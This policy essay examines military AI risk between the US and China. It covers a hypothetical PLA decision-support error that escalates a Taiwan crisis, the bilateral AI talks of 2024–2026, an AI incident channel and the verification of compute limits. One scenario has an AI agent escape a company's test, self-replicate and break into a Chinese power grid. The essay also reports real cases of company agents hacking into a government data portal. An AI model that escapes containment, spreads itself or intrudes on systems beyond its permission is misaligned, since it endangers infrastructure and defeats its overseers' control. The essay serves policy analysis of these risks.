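The Department of Defense, which also has secret intelligence, writes that the PLA "continued experimenting" with AI throughout 2024. Both the tenders and the department's account describe a military trying many uses of AI at once, but neither shows that Chinese commanders already depend on it.

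### How a mistake could start a war over Taiwan

Suppose China has begun a blockade of Taiwan. American commanders fear a missile attack on their bases in Japan, so they scatter their aircraft among smaller airfields and send up tanker planes to refuel them. A Chinese decision-support system combines satellite images of these movements with social media posts about cancelled leave. In the simulated wars used to train the system, such movements usually came before an American attack, so it puts the chance of an attack within the hour at 90 per cent.

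The Chinese general in charge of the region expects to lose his radars and missile launchers if he waits. He asks Beijing for permission to disable the satellites that American forces use to communicate, which might weaken the attack without killing anyone. Leaders in Beijing see the same assessment and agree. The American commanders suddenly lose contact with some of their forces. They conclude that the missile attack they feared has begun, and bomb the launchers on the Chinese mainland.

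The table separates what is known about each step from what is guesswork.

| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Software judges American intentions | PLA units have asked for systems that predict events from public data | That such a system works and would advise commanders in a crisis |
| The judgement is wrong | The PLA hasn't fought for decades, so it has few real examples to train on | How often such a system would be wrong |
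| The general has little time | The PLA wants AI to speed up decisions | That an hour's delay would cost him his launchers |
| He relies on the software | The PLA distrusts its officers' judgement and hopes AI will make up for it | That he would follow the software despite his own doubts |
| China disables satellites | PLA doctrine calls for attacks on communications, and China has destroyed a satellite in orbit | That Beijing would do this on a warning alone |
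| American forces strike back | An attack on satellites could also be the opening of a larger attack | That American leaders would strike before they knew more |

There is evidence for individual steps by which military AI could lead to escalation, but none for the whole sequence. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on decision-support systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. This is their expert judgement, and they didn't test it in an experiment or a war game.

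The second step is plausible even with good software. Suppose the Americans prepare an attack on one day in 20 during a crisis, and the system detects 95 per cent of these preparations and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other days. About 83 per cent of its alarms will be right. But armies do many unusual things in a crisis to protect themselves, and these can resemble preparations for an attack. If they raised the false alarm rate to 10 per cent, only a third of the alarms would be right. The general might still trust the system because of its excellent record in peacetime.

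The PLA's own propaganda could make the errors worse. During military exercises in May and October 2024, China used accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's strength, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). A program that gauged Taiwanese morale from social media might mistake those posts for the views of real citizens.

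AI could also prevent such a war. A system that recognised the aircraft movements as defensive, or detected that nobody was loading bombs, would give the general a reason to wait. Whether AI makes a crisis safer depends on how accurate it is in situations it has never encountered, which nobody can measure well in peacetime.

A phone call might also correct the mistake, but the PLA has sometimes refused to talk. Late in 2024 it turned down a call from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and a meeting with the defence secretary. The Department of Defense thinks the PLA uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. If so, the PLA would be least likely to answer during a crisis.

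### Speed against central control

The Party has good reasons not to let a computer or a junior officer start a war. It wants a loyal army and has had trouble with its generals. By early 2025, corruption investigations had led to the removal of a defence minister and the suspension of the PLA's political chief. One of the two vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, had apparently been suspended too. In multi-domain precision warfare, a central command directs the forces, and AI can make central control easier by giving senior leaders more information about distant units.

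Central control makes it less likely that a nervous officer will act alone. But if every headquarters relies on the same software, a mistaken assessment reaches all of them at once, and nobody has an independent reason to question it. The purges might also make generals more inclined to follow the software, since a general who overruled it and was wrong would have to justify that decision.

Central control also depends on communications, which an enemy would try to cut. A drone that loses contact with its operator must either give up its mission or continue by itself. The pressure to delegate decisions to machines is therefore strongest for drones in a war already under way. It is much weaker for the decision to start a war, because Beijing would probably accept some delay to keep control.

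Chinese experts know that military AI has problems. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, defence engineers and academics discussed the obstacles to developing and using it. These experts also saw the technology as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. The articles are too old to show what officers think of today's language models.

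The PLA's purchases are more recent evidence of caution. Probasco and colleagues think the small budgets may mean the PLA doesn't expect much from any single project. The PLA has also asked for software to detect deepfakes, so at least some units worry about false information.

Doubts about AI help only if officers can find out when a system is wrong. The PLA has no recent experience of war, so it tests its plans mostly in exercises, simulations and war games, where special units imitate American forces. If those units behave differently from real American forces, the officers and the software may learn the same mistake.

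The PLA may also be too confident that it can control a conflict once it starts. The Department of Defense sees growing "confidence and comfort" with escalation in published Chinese military writings, which it relies on because the strategy itself is secret. The same writings also tell the PLA to avoid war when it can and to keep any war limited. But the PLA can limit only its own attacks, not the enemy's response. In the example, Beijing chose what it thought was a mild measure, and the Americans took it for the start of a major attack.

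### The American half of the problem

The United States is taking similar risks. Its Maven Smart System is also a decision-support system. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to millions of its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reports that it planned to add xAI's Grok models early in 2026, for work with sensitive but unclassified information. Using a chatbot for office work is very different from using AI to choose targets, but it may get people used to accepting a machine's answers. Defence Secretary Hegseth's push to adopt AI quickly adds to the risk.

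An American system could also mistake a Chinese exercise for an invasion. In 2024 the PLA practised striking targets at sea and on land and blocking access to ports, all of which it would do in a real attack on Taiwan. If an American system gave a false warning of invasion during the next such exercise, a commander who feared losing his ships in the first hour might fire first. The Department of Defense says that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, which could make American officers more likely to believe such a warning.

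Some American countermeasures could make a Chinese error more likely. Probasco and colleagues want Washington to talk with Beijing about the responsible use of decision-support systems, but they also recommend that the United States buy military technology faster and invest in deceiving Chinese sensors. Deception that protects an aircraft carrier in wartime could mislead a Chinese system during a crisis and start the fighting. A promise to keep people in control of weapons wouldn't prevent this, because in the Taiwan example a person approves every attack.

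## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

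### From Geneva to Shenzhen

U.S. and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted to discuss specific risks. That August the two sides agreed to meet again, but the talks did not continue under the next U.S. president. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

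Contact resumed unofficially in April 2026, when three American researchers visited Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI with Chinese officials, academics and companies. Their paper, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), concluded that there was a basis for structured talks.

President Trump went to Beijing in May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI for the "common welfare of the international community" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a different aim in remarks reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then "roll those out to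 the world", and he doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead.

The talks took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' passages together, and they are nearly identical. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

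The American and Chinese texts differ only slightly. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House expected the next meeting "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026". Because the texts largely match, this is the firmest agreement the two countries have on AI, although a promise to exchange views requires very little of them. Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

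In a prepared speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent, an American official, said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on military AI. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said, and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Frudd (2026), *Bessent*). Trump said the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

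The Chinese account is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view rather than something Trump agreed to, and doesn't mention military AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, confirms that no written statement released after the meeting includes the understanding Bessent described.

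| Meeting | In official texts | Only said aloud, or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China announces talks between the governments | Bessent: guardrails based on American practices and values |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel, in both countries' texts | American proposal: alerts for threats to national security |
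| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call for cooperation on safety and for human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: human involvement in military decisions |

Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's account, but the account is consistent with Xi's words, and Xi had already accepted the narrower promise on nuclear weapons. Bessent described the understanding in two ways, once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". A drone that picked and attacked a lorry by itself would break the first rule but might not break the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

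The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again as part of the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a conflict. Such a scenario can be used to test the incident channel.

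Suppose that engineers at a power company in Guangdong find an intruder in the computers that balance the regional grid. The attack is coming from rented servers in Virginia. The intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a test at an American company, but nobody in China knows that. As far as Chinese officials can tell, it could equally be a criminal with a stolen account or an American military unit preparing to black out southern China.

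OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also warns that one side could mistake such an incident for intentional escalation.

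The table shows one way a channel could handle the case. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Time since discovery | Who acts | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The power company alerts the Chinese authorities | Which computers are affected, and whether the intruder can cut the power |
| 2 hours | A duty officer in Beijing contacts Washington | Which servers the attack came from, and when it began |
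| 3 hours | American officials find the AI company | Who was using those servers, and for what |
| 4 hours | The company stops the agent, and Washington replies | Whether any part of the government was involved, which passwords the agent has, and where else it went |
| 5 hours | Both governments brief their military commanders | That the other side has replied, and what remains uncertain |
| 1 day | Engineers in both countries look for surviving copies | What the agent's code and network traffic look like |
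| Several weeks | Washington sends a full report | What went wrong, and what the company has changed |

Speed matters because the agent may copy itself. If the number of infected computers doubles every six hours, stopping the agent after four hours keeps the number below twice what it was at discovery. Speed also matters because Chinese commanders would spend those hours deciding whether their country was under attack.

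The slowest step may be inside the company. After Hugging Face announced the July attack, OpenAI took five days to come forward. At the same doubling rate, the number of infected computers would grow about a million-fold in five days, unless the agent first ran out of computers it could break into. If the target had been a Chinese power company, a duty officer in Washington might have had no useful information to share for most of a week. For a channel between governments to work, companies must be able to trace their own agents quickly, and officials must know whom to call at each company.

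According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent's speech describes each country alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models. In the Guangdong case, the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did, so the channel must also let one government ask the other a question and get an answer.

Washington's answer also has to be believable, because American spies caught in a Chinese power grid would have good reason to blame a runaway AI agent. Washington could support its story by stopping the intrusion and listing every computer the agent had reached, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own records. A list that included computers they hadn't yet found would be fairly persuasive, because spies don't like to give up access that nobody has noticed. It still wouldn't be proof, since an agency could reveal some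 of its access to protect the rest.

Using the channel would require both sides to reveal sensitive information. China would be disclosing a weakness in its power grid to a rival, and the United States would be handing over records that show what an American model can do. Either government might prefer to keep quiet about a small incident, and the two would then have no practice using the channel before a large one.

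If the agent were Chinese and the victim an American water company, the questions would be the same, but American officials might be more suspicious. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". He was wrong about the July attack, which involved OpenAI's models, but an official who believed him would be slow to accept that a Chinese agent had escaped by accident.

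Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, says the real questions are how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". The Treasury and a vice premier responsible for trade have led the talks so far. They speak to each other regularly, whereas the PLA has sometimes refused calls. But trade officials can't recognise an escaped agent from its network traffic, and a dispute over chips or tariffs could interrupt the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing was threatening countermeasures against Washington's new chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

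A direct line between the two militaries could help with the worst cases. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. They could start with a drill to test whether calls are answered in the middle of the night.

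### Two governments that won't slow down

An incident channel limits the damage after an accident. Slowing development might prevent some accidents, but neither government has agreed to it.

Beijing rejected Amodei's September plan mainly because it combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls. The objection is reasonable from Beijing's perspective, since China would have had to trust a pause designed to keep the United States ahead. Beijing also puts growth first.

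Distrust of American motives adds to this. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions whatever happened, and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Bessent, by contrast, had said that American strength made the talks possible. If officials on each side think the other is talking out of weakness, they will probably treat an offer to slow AI development as a reason to accelerate their own.

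But Washington never made such an offer. Amodei runs a company, and the administration opposed his idea both at home and abroad. Beijing's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond if an American president proposed equal limits on both countries and dropped the chip controls. No one has tested this, but Gao Wen's insistence on development and the hostility of many Chinese engineers suggest that Beijing would be unenthusiastic.

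In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. After the Shenzhen meeting he sounded less certain, saying that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent, explaining the meeting, said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Kyle Chan told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

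### China's proposals for international bodies

China has made its own proposals for governing AI, which involve many more countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, lists several of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In October 2023 Beijing published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports discussing an international AI institution at the United Nations and opposes barriers to other countries' AI development. In July 2025 it issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them poorer.

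None of these proposals would limit how fast anyone develops AI. They offer poorer countries technology and a say in the rules, and give Beijing a leading role in writing those rules. The Chinese safety experts who want more could still use them, because an organisation with members and regular meetings could later take up testing standards or incident reports.

Beijing wants to work on AI through a large organisation in which it has many friends, but Washington objects to this approach and prefers to deal with China directly. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Still, both countries signed the G20's Carolina Principles on new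 technologies shortly before the September talks, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety*.

### What a slowdown would have to verify

If both governments agreed that no company would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in China's draft export rules, each would want to know that the other was complying. Each would have to check how many chips the other country has, what those chips are computing and what models its companies have built but not released.

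Smuggling complicates even counting chips, which sounds easiest because only a few companies make them. Epoch AI's plausible range for smuggled computing power in China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. To complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need a cluster of about 14,500 H100s working at two fifths of their top speed on 8-bit numbers. The difference between Epoch's low and high figures is enough for 90 such clusters. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled chips, which would give American prosecutors evidence of many crimes. The United States would have to declare far more chips in total, including those that its armed forces and spy agencies use.

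Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still need to find out how it was being used, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could complete the training run with less than a fifth of its capacity while the rest served customers. Satellite photographs can show the building and its cooling equipment but not the calculations inside, so inspectors would need records from the data centre itself. Those records could reveal how large a model was, how long its training took and roughly how its developer trained it. American companies would then be disclosing some of their methods to the rivals they accuse of copying them, and Chinese companies would be revealing how much they depend on American chips and on answers from American models.

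A developer could also appear to stay under the limit by splitting one long training run into several shorter ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced, so the rule would have to count all the computation behind a model. Reinforcement learning is even harder to monitor, because training a model on tasks looks much like running it for customers. The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a run of 10^26 operations in three years would produce a model that takes 8 × 10^26 today.

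Internal models are the hardest to check and probably the most important. A company could obey the limit and still have an unreleased model improving its successor, the process that worries Amodei most. His plan would place outside inspectors in American companies, and a treaty would need something similar in China. The inspectors could test models on the company's computers, so the weights would never leave the building. But American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn the methods behind their lead, and Chinese companies would worry about American spies. Inspectors from a third country might ease both fears, though neither government would let them into a secret military laboratory.

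Imperfect verification can still be useful. A country that secretly exceeded the limit by half would gain little. To exceed it tenfold in the same 100 days, it would need about 145,000 H100s, which, with their servers and cooling, would use roughly 200 megawatts of electricity. An operation that large is much harder to hide, so each side might be confident of catching the violations that matter most.

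A promise not to release a certain kind of model would be far easier to check, since anyone can see a release. It would keep dangerous open-weight models away from criminals but would do nothing about agents that escape during a company's own tests. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. It proposes that they start by sharing tools and methods for a short list of technical risks, and keep export controls out of those talks. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would fit this approach. Each side could run the other's tests on its own models without revealing the models, but would have to decide whether to share the results.
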